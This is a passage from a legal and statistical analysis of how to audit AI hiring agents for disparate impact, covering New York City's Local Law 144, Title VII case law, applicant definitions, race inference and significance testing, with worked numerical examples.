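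Local Law 144 sets no pass mark, so "passing" an audit can only mean that somebody did the audit and posted it. According to the department's FAQ, the law does not require an employer to act on a bad result, though other discrimination laws might.

### Does the definition cover a hiring agent?

The law covers a tool only if it derives from machine learning or a similar technique, issues a "simplified output", and is used to "substantially assist or replace" human discretion in screening candidates.

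Under the rule, the first condition requires a computer to generate a prediction or classification, and to at least partly identify the inputs and their relative importance in order to make that prediction more accurate. A language model gets its weights from training, so a computer certainly set those. An employer could reply that the training improved the prediction of text, not of who suits a job, and that a manager supplied the criteria. This reply is weak when the agent drafts the criteria itself and marks some of them as must-haves, because a computer has then literally identified the inputs. It is a bit stronger when the agent only checks resumes against a list somebody else wrote.

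A simplified output is a prediction or classification, such as a score, tag, recommendation or ranking. It substantially assists a decision if the employer relies on it alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached another way.

The clearest case for coverage is an agent that rejects applicants who fail a requirement, with no human involved, because a rejection is a classification and the employer relies on it alone. I don't think a recruiter's power to reverse rejections changes this if recruiters seldom look at them.

 

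The same software may fall outside the law if the employer turns automatic rejection off and tells recruiters to treat the agent's score as one factor among several, with no more weight than, say, relevant experience. Wright and colleagues point out that two employers can run identical models and have different duties because they make decisions differently. Some employers in their sample posted statements that they don't rely solely on such tools, but that isn't enough to exempt them, because the law also covers a tool whose output is given the most weight. In its slides for auditors, *DCWP AEDT Educational Roundtable with Audit Industry*, the department advises employers to record how they used each tool and what other methods they used. Without such records, it would be hard to show how much weight a score carried.

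It is harder to say whether the law covers an agent that writes a prose summary of each application for a recruiter. If the summary ends with "strong match, recommend an interview", it contains a recommendation, which the rule lists as a form of "simplified output". If it only condenses the resume, the employer can argue that it neither predicts nor classifies anything. The rule exempts software that translates or transcribes existing text, such as a program that converts a PDF. But a summary is more than a transcript, because the agent chooses what to include, and a recruiter who reads only the summaries relies entirely on those choices. There are arguments for and against treating such a summary as a simplified output, and the department's FAQ doesn't address the question. If the law does apply, an auditor can compute a selection rate from the decisions the recruiter makes after reading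 the summaries.

The law doesn't cover choosing whom to contact about a job. The rule defines a candidate as a person who has applied for a specific position, and according to the FAQ, the audit and notice requirements don't apply to scanning a resume bank, reaching out to potential candidates or inviting applications. So New York requires no audit when Workable's agent searches for people and emails them, although California's regulations probably cover that step.

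It is less clear when a person the agent has contacted becomes a candidate. Under the rule, she is a candidate once she has submitted the necessary information in the format the employer requires. If the employer accepts her chat with the agent as an application, the law would seem to apply to whatever the agent does with her answers. If the employer asks her to fill in a form after the chat, the agent may have screened people out before the law applies.

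### One audit, many sets of instructions

A yearly audit is reasonable for fixed scoring models like HireVue's, which change about once a year. An agent's instructions or underlying model could change several times in that period. Neither the law nor the rule specifies how much a tool can change before its audit no longer applies.

The "tool" in the law could mean the agent as a product, in which case one audit covers every vacancy for a year, whatever instructions managers give the agent. It could also mean the configured process that screens applicants for a particular job, in which case each new set of instructions needs an audit before its first use. The statute's phrase "computational process" allows the second reading, but an independent audit for every vacancy would be so expensive that few employers would commission one voluntarily.

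The second reading would have the advantage of letting the auditor run new instructions on a set of resumes before the vacancy opened, because a new configuration has no history and the rule would therefore allow test data. Under the first reading, an employer with three years of records may not rely on an audit that uses any test data, even if the model changed last month and the records come from earlier models.

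Pooling makes this worse because an auditor may combine records from several employers that use the same tool, even if they are hiring for different types of jobs. An employer may rely on a pooled audit if it has never used the tool before or if it contributed its own records, and the rule sets no minimum for how many.

A hypothetical retailer and bank use the same agent. The retailer's instructions count gaps in employment against an applicant, and the agent advances 250 of 500 men and 150 of 500 women. The bank's instructions favor customer service experience, and the agent advances 150 of 500 men and 250 of 500 women. The impact ratio is 0.60 for women at the retailer and 0.60 for men at the bank. The pooled audit shows 400 of 1,000 advancing in each group, a ratio of 1.00. Both employers may post that result. A third company can then adopt the agent with its own instructions and rely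 on the same audit, even though it contributed no applicant data.

Real cases needn't cancel out so neatly, but *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair* (Dunham, 2026) reports on a Stanford study that found tools passing bias audits while discriminating by race and role. Readers of a posted audit usually can't spot this problem. Gerchick and colleagues often couldn't tell how much of the data came from the employer that posted the report, and 62% of the audits didn't identify the job. Without version numbers, they also couldn't tell whether a tool had changed between its 2023 and 2024 audits. Some 2024 reports appeared to reuse data from the period the 2023 reports had covered.

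### What employers have published

Wright and colleagues measured how many employers had posted audits or notices. In October and November 2023, 155 Cornell students looked for these documents from 391 employers, randomly sampled from a list made up largely of companies that had recently hired Cornell graduates. The students searched each company's website and its LinkedIn and Indeed pages for up to 30 minutes, as a diligent job seeker might. The researchers then checked the students' findings.

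The students counted 18 employers with audit reports and 13 with notices. Of the 267 employers with jobs open in New York, 14 (5%) had posted an audit. The sample leans towards professional jobs. The students also didn't submit applications, so they would have missed any notices employers send only to applicants.

The study doesn't show that the 95% of employers without a posted audit were breaking the law. An employer with no posted audit may not use a covered tool, may have decided that its tool falls outside the definition, or may have an audit it prefers not to publish. The researchers use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which an outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer has violated the law. When they wrote to the employers, 26 replied, and 23 of those said the law didn't apply to them. One company said it used such tools elsewhere but had refrained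 from using them for New York jobs.

Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the published audits were below 0.80. This may be partly because employers with bad results kept them private. Auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market violate the four-fifths rule, and several had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it. A lawyer might well advise against posting a bad result, since the penalty for not posting is modest and a plaintiff could use a posted ratio of 0.60 as evidence.

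Gerchick and colleagues examined a larger, later collection of audits and found that 53% had at least one ratio below 0.80. This is compatible with the earlier count because each audit contains many ratios, and a single low one places the audit in the 53%. All the low ratios came from comparisons by race, or by race and sex combined, and none came from comparing men with women overall.

### How the city has enforced the law

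The city showed little sign of enforcing the law in its first two years. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reported that around 25 companies had filed audits by September 2024 and that the city had brought no enforcement actions. In June 2025 the department's commissioner told the City Council that her agency was not an expert in artificial intelligence or discrimination and had received no new resources for the law. She said that few people had complained and that the agency would continue with an "education-first approach" (*Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*, 2025).

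The New York State Comptroller, who audits public agencies, examined the department's work from July 2023 to June 2025 and published the results in December 2025. The department had reviewed 32 companies' posted audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 potential violations, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The department had reached its conclusions without using its formal workbook for such reviews or consulting the city's technology office, although it could have done both.

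According to Timko and Schmidt in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, the potential violations concerned audit quality, auditor independence, data and methods, and public posting. Both work for DCI, a firm that performs these audits and would gain from stricter enforcement. All 32 companies came from lists of employers that had already published an audit, so they had at least tried to comply. The review found about half as many potential violations as companies even in this group, which gives no reassurance about employers that published nothing.

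The low number of complaints isn't reassuring either. The Comptroller's staff made test calls to 311, the city's public information line, and 75% of them never reached the department. One caller was told to take the complaint to the employer accused of breaking the law. Even a perfect hotline would be of limited help, because applicants rarely know that an agent screened them, let alone whether anyone audited it.

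The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it relied on complaints because its resources were limited. It accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to track complaints properly, monitor whether employers renew their audits each year, consult the technology office, and use interviews and demonstrations of the tools. Demonstrations would be especially useful for agents, since a posted table of ratios doesn't show what instructions an agent was following. But the department declined to look for violations that no one had complained about, to study why complaints are so rare, or to fully investigate the 17 potential violations.

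As of 2026, the agency has a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a law firm alert from November, reports that the agency now has more money and staff and a new research and analytics division. It lists algorithmic decision-making among Levine's early priorities and advises companies to inventory their automated employment decision tools. Levine emphasized enforcing existing laws in a speech that autumn, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026).

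The city's own pages don't show the 2026 amendments to Local Law 144 that some websites mention. In late August 2026, the department's page on the law, *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, listed only the 2021 law and the 2023 rule. The confusion may come from the New York City Council's *Local Law 25* (2026), which orders a study of how algorithmic tools and automated employment decision tools affect employees. Its title suggests that it doesn't change the audit requirement.

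## Deciding what exactly is being tested

A tester has to decide whose selections to count before computing a selection rate. This is also a legal question, because a disparate impact plaintiff must show that the employer uses a "particular employment practice" that causes the disparity. The phrase comes from Title VII, which doesn't define it. In *Griggs*, the practices were a diploma requirement and two written tests, which were easy to identify.

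It is harder with an agent. Suppose a retail chain uses one hiring agent to fill sales jobs at 50 stores, and each store manager gives the agent her own instructions. At least five things could count as the practice:

- the language model underneath the agent
- one configuration, such as the agent as set up for the Denver store
- one step, such as resume screening
- the whole process for a job, from application to offer
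- the chain's policy of delegating hiring to the agent

The choice can change the result, because opposite gaps at different stores can cancel out, as they can in a pooled New York audit.

### The model or the configuration

One test of the model could serve thousands of employers, but a language model on its own has no applicants and no pass mark, so it has no selection rate. *Towards Effective Discrimination Testing for Generative AI* (2024) makes a similar legal distinction. Disparate impact doctrine could apply if an employer used a model like GPT-4 to screen resumes and decide who gets an interview, but many uses of generative AI don't directly allocate jobs or anything else that existing discrimination law covers.

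Anyone who tests a model for hiring has to give it a job description, and the result may depend on which one. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) argues that auditors need to check, before deployment, how AI systems respond to the wording of job postings. A good result applies only to the postings the tester used. Testing the model can still help an employer choose between vendors, since a model that does badly across many postings is probably a poor choice.

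A configuration is the closest thing an agent has to Duke Power's exam, because the employer chose it, can change it, and uses it to pass some applicants and reject others. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026), a study of data from the hiring-algorithm vendor pymetrics, similarly analyzes each position separately, because pymetrics' recommendations influence hiring for many positions at many employers. It reports the share of positions that show adverse impact alongside the aggregate ratio. The argument for separate analysis is stronger for an agent, because its criteria can differ between two stores hiring for the same job.

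The main drawback is that a store with 40 applicants gives a tester very little data. *Proxy Discrimination After Students for Fair Admissions* (2025), a work of legal scholarship, explains that a "policy or practice" must be a decision tool that a company applies routinely and broadly. This can be read as requiring enough observations to rule out chance. A configuration that one store used for one vacancy might not qualify. An employer that rewrote its instructions every week could claim that each version was a new practice with too few applicants to test. A court seems very unlikely to accept that. To get enough data, though, a tester will often have to group configurations that differ only slightly.

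### One step or the whole process

*Wards Cove* shows why plaintiffs usually have to challenge individual steps. At an Alaska salmon cannery, most cannery workers were nonwhite and most other workers were white. The court of appeals held that this imbalance was enough to establish an initial case of disparate impact. As the Office of Legal Counsel recounts, the Supreme Court disagreed and required the workers to isolate the specific hiring practices responsible. The justices reasoned that an imbalance can have many innocent causes, and that employers who faced lawsuits over the raw numbers would resort to quotas.

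The Office of Legal Counsel gives constitutional reasons for applying this requirement strictly. It also gives a practical reason, which is that an employer can't show that a practice is necessary until somebody identifies it. So a plaintiff suing the retail chain would need evidence that a particular practice, such as the agent's resume screening, rejected women at a higher rate. Showing that the sales force is mostly male would not be enough.

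The 1991 exception for elements that can't be separated relaxes this requirement. The same subsection also excuses an employer from justifying a practice that it proves did not cause the disparity.

An employer can often separate an agent's criteria by experiment, deleting them one at a time and rerunning the same applications. A rejected applicant can't do this, and if the agent recorded only "advance" or "reject", she can't use its records to separate the criteria either. The statute doesn't specify whether elements count as separable when only the employer can separate them. A plaintiff could reasonably argue that an employer who never ran the experiment shouldn't benefit from her inability to run it, but the law on this isn't settled.

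Even full access to the agent doesn't always reveal the cause of adverse impact. In *Deconstructing Disparate Impact*, Paetzold and Willborn use the word "concurrence" for the problems that arise when an employer screens applicants with two or more practices, and they show that it makes causation harder to analyze. Suppose an agent requires weekend availability and an unbroken work history, and 100 men and 100 women apply. Eighty men and 80 women meet the first requirement, and 80 men and 80 women meet the second, so each requirement has an impact ratio of 1.00.

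Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for a job, and an agent screens them on two requirements that each reject 20 men and 20 women. The same 20 men fail both requirements, so 80 men pass. The 20 women who fail the first are different from the 20 who fail the second, so 60 women pass. The women's pass rate is 0.75 times the men's. Removing either requirement eliminates the gap, so rerunning the agent without each one in turn doesn't identify one of them as the cause. This seems a better reason to treat the process as one practice than the general complaint that language models are hard to interpret.

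The compounding of small gaps across stages raises a similar problem. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply to stores that share a configuration, and the agent handles three stages:

| Stage | Men passing | Women passing | Impact ratio for women |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Resume screening | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 450 of 1,000 (45%) | 0.90 |
| Chat with the agent | 200 of 500 (40%) | 162 of 450 (36%) | 0.90 |
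| Final ranking | 100 of 200 (50%) | 73 of 162 (45%) | 0.90 |
| Whole process | 100 of 1,000 (10%) | 73 of 1,000 (7.3%) | 0.73 |

The whole process fails the four-fifths rule even though every stage satisfies it. A woman who sued could argue that one agent running one configuration is a single practice. The chain could reply that the stages are separable, because it has separate counts for each, and that none of them falls below 0.80. That reply fits the wording of the statute quite well, but it isn't a complete defense. With 1,000 applicants in each group, the gap at resume screening is statistically significant even though the ratio is 0.90.

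If resume screening instead passes 500 men but only 300 women, its ratio is 0.60. If the chat then passes 200 men and 200 women, and the final ranking passes 100 of each, the ratio for the whole process is 1.00. An employer who computed only that ratio would think the agent was fine.

The U.S. Supreme Court decided a case like this in *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982). A Connecticut state agency gave a written exam to 48 Black and 259 white candidates for permanent supervisor positions. About 54% of the Black candidates and 80% of the white candidates passed, a ratio of 0.68. Four Black employees who were already provisional supervisors failed the exam and sued. About a month before the trial, the state promoted people from the list of those who had passed, using what the court of appeals characterized as an affirmative-action program. It promoted 22.9% of the 48 Black candidates and 13.5% of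 the 259 white candidates. The state argued that this "bottom line" was a complete defense.

The Court rejected the defense five to four. The majority held that Title VII protects individuals, so promoting other Black candidates did not make up for excluding these four with an exam that nobody had shown to be related to the job. Likewise, a woman the agent rejected at resume screening could sue the retail chain even though it hired as many women as men.

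Justice Powell, dissenting, thought it inconsistent for the plaintiffs to use group statistics to prove that the exam had an impact, then object when the state answered with group statistics for the whole process. His point is logically fair, but the majority's rule is the law. According to a footnote in the U.S. Supreme Court's opinion, the agencies that wrote the Uniform Guidelines considered the bottom line of the whole process when deciding whether to start enforcement action, but not when processing an individual's charge.

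The Connecticut exam in *Teal* was a pass-fail barrier, as are Workable's disqualifying criteria. An applicant who misses a nice-to-have, however, can make up for it on other criteria. *Teal* therefore applies less directly to a nice-to-have than to the score cutoff, which eliminates applicants.

For most employers, then, the best unit to test is probably one configuration at each point where applicants can drop out. Testers should also use the same records to compute the ratio for the whole process, because the stage ratios alone would not show the 0.73 in the first example.

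### Is an agent like a manager with discretion?

The chain's policy of delegating to the agent is the largest of the five units. Testing it means pooling the applicants from all 50 stores and attributing every rejection to one decision at headquarters. Whether a court would accept the policy as a practice depends largely on whether an agent is more like an exam or a manager using her own judgment.

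The U.S. Supreme Court held in *Watson v. Fort Worth Bank & Trust* (1988) that disparate impact law covers managers' judgment. A Black employee had lost four promotions to white applicants at a bank that had no precise criteria for the jobs and relied on the opinions of white supervisors. The court of appeals held that she could challenge such a system only as disparate treatment, but all eight justices who took part disagreed. The Court reasoned that if disparate impact law applied only to standardized tests, an employer could shield a test from challenge by adding a brief interview and refusing to make the test score decisive. By the same reasoning, an employer can't avoid the law by giving an agent loose instructions instead of a pass mark.

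The justices split on how hard it should be to win such cases. Four expected plaintiffs to have trouble identifying the specific practice, especially where an employer mixed personal judgment with fixed rules. They also thought employers would often find judgment easier to defend than a test, because many jobs need qualities that no test measures. Three objected that an employer shouldn't escape liability by reciting vague, inoffensive-sounding criteria.

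The case for scrutinizing subjective decisions less strictly is much weaker when an agent makes them. The bank's supervisors knew the candidates and the jobs, while an agent that screens resumes from strangers usually has only the documents and whatever the manager told it.

*Wal-Mart v. Dukes* (2011) made it much harder to challenge many managers' decisions together. Three women sued on behalf of some 1.5 million current and former female employees over pay and promotions, which Wal-Mart left to local supervisors. The Supreme Court refused to let the women proceed as a class. It found that they had identified no specific employment practice apart from the "bare existence of delegated discretion" (quoted in Ogletree's *Finds Wal-Mart Workers’ Claims Lack “Commonality”*). According to the law firm blog Employment Law Report, five of the nine justices joined this part of the opinion, which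 described local discretion as a common and presumptively reasonable way to run a business.

The ruling was about class actions, so an individual can still bring a *Watson* claim. But a disparate impact claim needs statistics, and a single store rarely has enough applicants to provide them.

*Proxy Discrimination After Students for Fair Admissions* considers it unclear whether using an algorithmic decision tool amounts to a policy or practice. One argument that it does not is that discretion given to lower-level managers is not a policy or practice, and a company can delegate decisions to machines as it does to managers. The comparison suits agents better than fixed scoring models. An agent, like a manager, may apply criteria that nobody wrote down and weigh them differently from one vacancy to the next. Its stated reasons may not match what drove the decision. If a chain's 50 store managers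 each write their own instructions for the agent, the chain has also left much of the discretion with the managers themselves.

However, one of two important differences is that the same model acts in every store. Justice Scalia wrote in *Dukes* that the women needed "some glue" to hold together the reasons for millions of separate decisions. ABA Journal's *Supreme Court Rules Against Wal-Mart Employees Seeking Huge Class Action* notes that the women were not challenging a biased testing procedure, which would have been a different sort of case. A shared model might be the glue. A federal court accepted a similar idea at a preliminary stage of *Mobley v. Workday*, where it described the use of Workday's recommendation system as a "unified policy", according to *Operational Agency* (2026).

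The other difference is that a tester can have an agent judge the same applications again with no memory of the first time, which a human manager can't do. This is possible only if the employer has saved the agent's configuration and the vendor still offers that version of the model.

A disparity across stores that share a model may have a cause other than the model. To help find the cause, the tester runs one set of applications through all 50 stores' configurations. If the impact ratio for women is below 0.80 in 45 of them, the cause is probably something the stores share, such as the model or the vendor's built-in instructions, and the delegation policy is a sensible unit to test. If women do worse in 25 stores and men do worse in the other 25, the managers' instructions are probably responsible. This is much closer to *Dukes*, and the tester should examine each store's configuration separately.

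### When the human reviewer belongs inside the tested unit

Many employers have a recruiter review the agent's recommendations. Testing the agent alone would overstate the adverse impact if recruiters correct biased recommendations, and understate it if they add their own bias.

*No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment on how people respond to biased recommendations. The researchers recruited participants online in the United States and got usable data from 528. Each participant read a job description and five resumes, and had four minutes to pick three people to interview. Four of the resumes were about equally good, two from White men and two from Black, Asian or Hispanic men. The researchers signaled race through names and membership in student and ethnic organizations. The fifth candidate was clearly unqualified, which let the researchers discard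 choices by people who weren't paying attention.

Participants did this four times, first with no AI recommendations and then with neutral, moderately biased and severely biased ones in random order. The researchers simulated the recommendations. For the moderate level, they copied the average racial preferences that three real language models had shown when ranking resumes. The severely biased recommendations included every candidate from one group and none from the other. Some participants saw bias that matched common stereotypes about race and job status, and others saw the opposite.

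Each usable choice contained three of the four qualified candidates, so it had to include either both White candidates or both non-White ones. This makes it possible to convert the results into impact ratios. If 90.4% of choices have a White majority, White candidates have a selection rate of 95.2% and the others 54.8%, a ratio of 0.58. The lowest ratio the design allows is 0.50. These are the results for the eight high-status jobs, with the ratios calculated from the probabilities that Wilson and colleagues published:

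| AI recommendations | Probability of a White majority | Impact ratio for the less favored group |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 49.3% | 0.99 |
| Neutral | 48.8% | 0.98 |
| Moderately favor White candidates | 75.0% | 0.71 |
| Severely favor White candidates | 90.4% | 0.58 |
| Moderately favor non-White candidates | 25.0% | 0.71 |
| Severely favor non-White candidates | 9.3% | 0.57 |

Participants chose almost evenly when they had no recommendations or neutral ones. With moderately biased recommendations, their choices did not differ significantly from the AI's. They slightly resisted severely biased recommendations but still followed them about 90% of the time. The pattern was similar for the eight low-status jobs. Even people who rated the recommendations as poor often shifted towards them. The researchers conclude in a Brookings article, *AI’s threat to individual autonomy in hiring decisions*,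 that rules requiring a human in the loop are inadequate.

The participants in the experiment weren't working recruiters filling their own vacancies, though those with more hiring experience did not respond detectably differently. Most real reviewers also don't have to pick exactly three people out of five. The researchers dropped about a third of the trials, some because participants chose the unqualified candidate and others because of an error in how often the system had recommended each group. Still, it seems unsafe to assume that a reviewer will cancel out an agent's bias, and *Watson* suggests that adding a reviewer doesn't take the agent's part of the decision outside disparate impact law.

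The tester should include the reviewer in the tested unit if she reads every application before anyone is rejected, because her decisions then determine who passes. If the agent rejects 600 of 1,000 applicants and she sees only the other 400, she can't reverse those 600 rejections. The tester should then calculate a separate impact ratio for the agent's rejections, as in *Teal*, and treat her decisions as a later stage.

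Where recruiters can reverse automatic rejections, as in Workable's product, the records should show whether recruiters reverse them often enough for reversals to count as part of the process.

An employer that saves both the agent's recommendations and the reviewers' decisions can measure what the review changes. If the agent recommends 500 of 1,000 men and 350 of 1,000 women, the ratio of the women's selection rate to the men's is 0.70. If 480 men and 345 women go forward after review, the ratio is 0.72, so the reviewers have barely changed the outcome. A vendor that tests its agent without the employer's recruiters can measure only the ratio before review.

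## Measuring impact in the agent's real decisions

An employer that has used a hiring agent for a few months can compute selection rates from the agent's past decisions about real applicants. Most of the work is preparing the records needed to calculate these rates.

### What to record

Everyone who sits a written exam answers the same questions, and the employer can look up the question paper years later. An agent's criteria may exist only in a manager's conversation with the software. Unless someone saves them, nobody can later tell which criteria a rejected applicant failed. For every decision, the employer should save:

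- the configuration, including the exact model version, the full instructions, the criteria as they stood at that moment, and settings such as the cutoff score
- the inputs, meaning the resume as the agent received it and any chat with the applicant
- each step the agent took, such as a search, a message or a rating on one criterion
- the outcome of each step, and whether the agent or a person decided it
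- the time

Timestamps let a tester separate selection procedures used under one job title. If a manager makes weekend availability a requirement two weeks into a vacancy, the tester can compute one impact ratio for applicants judged before the change and another for those judged after. If the software then rescores the earlier applicants, the employer should keep both scores and count the one that determined whether the person advanced.

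Rejection, withdrawal and silence need separate codes. An applicant who stops answering the agent's questions has not failed an assessment, but a tester should still check whether women abandon the chat more often than men. Under the Uniform Guidelines (EEOC, 2024), a selection-rate ratio above 0.80 can still amount to adverse impact if the employer's actions disproportionately discouraged applicants from one group.

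A rule written for federal contractors is a good model for logging an agent's searches. As reproduced by J. J. Keller, a compliance publisher, the rule requires contractors to keep the criteria and date of each database search, along with the resumes of the qualified people they considered. The executive order behind the contractor rules has been revoked, but an employer could give its agent the same logging requirement in a line or two of instructions.

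The federal regulation *Preservation of records made or kept* (eCFR) requires employers to keep any hiring record they make for one year after making it or after the personnel action, whichever is later. An agent's logs seem to count as "other records having to do with hiring". Once somebody files a discrimination charge, the employer must keep all relevant records until the case ends, including the applications of everyone else who applied for the same job. California requires employers to keep hiring records for four years.

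The Guidelines allow employers with many applicants to keep impact data on only a sample, provided the sample is large enough and represents the applicant population. Sampling suits an exam better than an agent, because a 5% sample of a year's applicants might include almost nobody from the one week when the agent ran on different instructions.

The EEOC's (2026) proposal to end the EEO-1 report would keep the general duty to preserve hiring records but remove some duties to sort them by race and sex. Together with the separate plan to drop the Guidelines' recordkeeping rules, this could leave employers required to keep an agent's logs but not to know the race or sex of the applicants it rejected. The law firm Ogletree Deakins (2026) advises employers to keep collecting demographic data and to have lawyers direct the analysis so that it stays privileged. It also warns that employers that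 purge records may be penalized for destroying evidence and lose their best defense.

The Guidelines also allow federal agencies to infer that a selection process had an adverse impact if the employer has not kept impact data and a group is underrepresented in the job compared with the labor market. The EEOC is unlikely to use this power soon, given its current policy, but the records would still be missing if that policy changed.

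### Who counts as an applicant

Suppose an agent searches 5,000 profiles, emails 200 people, chats with the 60 who reply and recommends 20. The selection rate could be 20 out of 60, out of 200 or out of 5,000.

Under a definition that the EEOC has used since 1979, an applicant is someone who "has indicated an interest in being considered" for a job, and how people indicate that interest depends on the employer's procedures. Most of the 60 people who replied would probably qualify. The 140 who ignored the email would not, and neither would the 4,800 whom the agent never contacted.

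In 2004 the EEOC and other federal agencies proposed a narrower definition of "applicant" for online hiring. The employer had to be filling a particular position, and the person had to show interest in that position and follow the employer's standard procedure for applying. A person who chatted with an agent but never completed the application form would not have counted as an applicant. The agencies never finalized the proposal, and the EEOC lists it as withdrawn in March 2008.

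The OFCCP, the Labor Department office that oversaw federal contractors, proposed its own definition of an "Internet Applicant" at about the same time. The definition counted only people who had the advertised basic qualifications for the job. This is sensible when thousands of people apply with one click, but it can hide adverse impact when an agent drafts the qualifications. Suppose 200 men and 200 women apply, and the agent makes an unbroken work history a basic qualification, which removes 20 men and 80 women. The agent then advances 90 of the remaining 180 men and 60 of the remaining 120 women, so both selection rates are 50% and the impact ratio is 1.00. If everyone who applied is counted, the rates are 45% for men and 30% for women, and the ratio is 0.67.

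A tester should therefore count everyone who applied and treat the basic qualifications as the first stage. The 2004 interagency proposal would similarly have required employers to examine such criteria for disproportionate effect, according to the law firm Akin Gump.

The proposal also covered searches. Employers would have compared the sex, race and ethnicity of the people in the search results with census or workforce data. Although the agencies withdrew it, this comparison is still one of the few ways to measure an agent's search. If an agent finds 150 men and 50 women for a job in which the local workforce is 40% women, it has found women at half the rate of men:

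(50 / 0.40) ÷ (150 / 0.60) = 0.50

The size of the workforce cancels out, so the tester only needs to know its composition. But the workforce may be the wrong comparison, because the agent can only find people who are in the database it searches. If women make up 30% of the suitable profiles there, the ratio is 0.78, and much of the original gap comes from the database. Only the vendor is likely to know that percentage, so employers should ask for it.

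The analysis should also have a separate row for people the agent recruits. Under the Guidelines, even a large gap may not be adverse impact, because special recruiting can make a group's applicants atypical. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply on their own, and 40 of each group advance. The employer then has the agent invite another 100 women with less experience, and 20 of them advance. The overall ratio for women falls from 1.00 to 0.75, although the agent treats the original applicants the same as before.

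None of these definitions determines whether the employer is liable. According to the EEOC's guidance on the 1979 definition, the duty to avoid unlawful recruiting practices applies however "applicant" is defined.

### Finding out applicants' race and sex

When the EEO-1 report began in 1966, the EEOC told employers to identify workers' race by looking at them and discouraged asking. In 2005, it made self-identification the preferred method instead. An agent screening resumes cannot see applicants, so the choice is between asking them their race and inferring it.

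Asking applicants is better, but many decline to answer. The employer should give everyone a voluntary form at the start. If the form comes after the resume screen, the data will omit the people the agent screened out. The agent should not have access to the answers, because letting it read an applicant's race while judging her could lead to disparate treatment. The Guidelines also call for safeguards against misuse of these records.

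Nonresponse distorts an impact ratio if, within a group, the agent advances people who fill in the demographic form at a different rate from people who don't. A tester can partly check for this by comparing the overall rates for respondents and nonrespondents. If 50% of respondents advanced but only 35% of nonrespondents did, the two sets of applicants differ in some way related to advancement, and the published ratio deserves less trust. Similar rates are only mildly reassuring, because gaps within different groups may offset each other. It is therefore useful to also calculate worst-case bounds, as Gerchick and colleagues did for New York audits.

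Analysts usually infer race by combining a person's surname with her address. Suppose 30% of people with an applicant's surname are Black and 70% are White, and Black people are four times as likely as White people to live in her neighborhood. The odds that she is Black are 0.3 × 4 to 0.7 × 1, or a probability of 63%. (This assumes that, within each race, surname is unrelated to where someone lives.) Analysts can infer sex from first names on the same principle, but the inference is less reliable for names that both sexes use.

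Random errors in inferring applicants' race make groups' selection rates look more alike than they are. Suppose an agent advances 60% of 1,000 White applicants and 40% of 1,000 Black applicants, a ratio of 0.67. If a quarter of each group is mislabeled as the other, the selection rate is 55% for people labeled White and 45% for those labeled Black. The ratio rises to 0.82, so the agent appears to pass the four-fifths rule even though its true ratio is well below the 0.80 threshold.

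Errors can also exaggerate a gap. Inferring race from addresses tends to mislabel Black applicants who live in mostly White neighborhoods as White. If the agent favors applicants from those neighborhoods, the measured rate for Black applicants will be too low, because the mislabeled applicants it advances are counted as White. Since a tester rarely knows which kind of error is larger, inferred data are a poor basis for declaring an agent either safe or biased. They may be the only data available for search results, however, because people who never applied have not filled in a form.

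### Is the gap more than luck?

The usual significance test for two selection rates is the pooled two-proportion z-test. If the groups have n₁ and n₂ applicants and selection rates p₁ and p₂, and p is the selection rate for both groups together, then

z = (p₁ − p₂) / √[p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

The z statistic is the observed gap divided by the typical gap that luck would produce if both groups had the same underlying chance of selection. If they did, z would fall outside −1.96 to 1.96 only about 5% of the time, and analysts conventionally call a result outside that range significant.

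The impact ratio measures how big a gap is, while z measures how hard it is to explain by chance, so they can disagree:

| Group 1 | Group 2 | Impact ratio | z |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 0.60 | 0.9 |
| 5,000 of 10,000 | 4,800 of 10,000 | 0.96 | 2.8 |

With ten applicants in each group, the ratio is far below 0.80, but advancing one fewer person from group 1 and one more from group 2 would have made the two groups' rates equal. With 10,000 in each group, the ratio is well above 0.80, but a gap of two percentage points is very unlikely to be due to chance.

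The z-test is an approximation that is unreliable with small numbers. A common rule is to use Fisher's exact test instead when equal selection rates would put fewer than five people in any cell of the table of selected and rejected applicants. Fisher's test takes the total number of selections as given and counts the ways to distribute them among the applicants. Suppose an agent advances 7 of 10 men and 2 of 10 women. The z-test gives 2.2, which is significant. But of the 167,960 ways to choose 9 people out of 20, 11,720 produce a gap at least this large in either direction, a probability of 7%, so the exact result is not significant. A vacancy at a single store will often have about this many applicants.

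Under the Uniform Guidelines, a selection-rate ratio below 0.80 may not be adverse impact if the numbers are small and the difference isn't statistically significant. A ratio above 0.80 may be adverse impact if the difference is significant "in both statistical and practical terms". The Guidelines don't specify how large a difference must be to be practically significant, and courts disagree on whether practical significance is required. In *Jones v. City of Boston*, a federal appeals court declined to require it. A ratio of 0.96 could therefore support a plausible claim if an agent screens tens of thousands of applicants.

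Courts consider sample size. Constangy's *Woefully thin statistics doom adverse impact claim* describes a man who challenged the interview questions and subjective scoring in a promotion process. The judge found his statistics insufficient, partly because the sample was small.

When an employer's own numbers are too small, the Guidelines allow evidence from a longer period, or from other places that used the procedure "in the same manner" in similar circumstances. An employer using an agent can rely on such evidence only if its records show that the agent's configuration was the same, or close enough that the differences are unlikely to matter.

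### One job at a time, or all together?

Pooling applicants from several jobs increases the sample but, as with New York's pooled audits, can conceal gaps in opposite directions. In this example an agent fills two jobs:

| | Group X advanced | Group Y advanced | Impact ratio | z |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Job A | 160 of 200 (80%) | 60 of 100 (60%) | 0.75, against Y | 3.7 |
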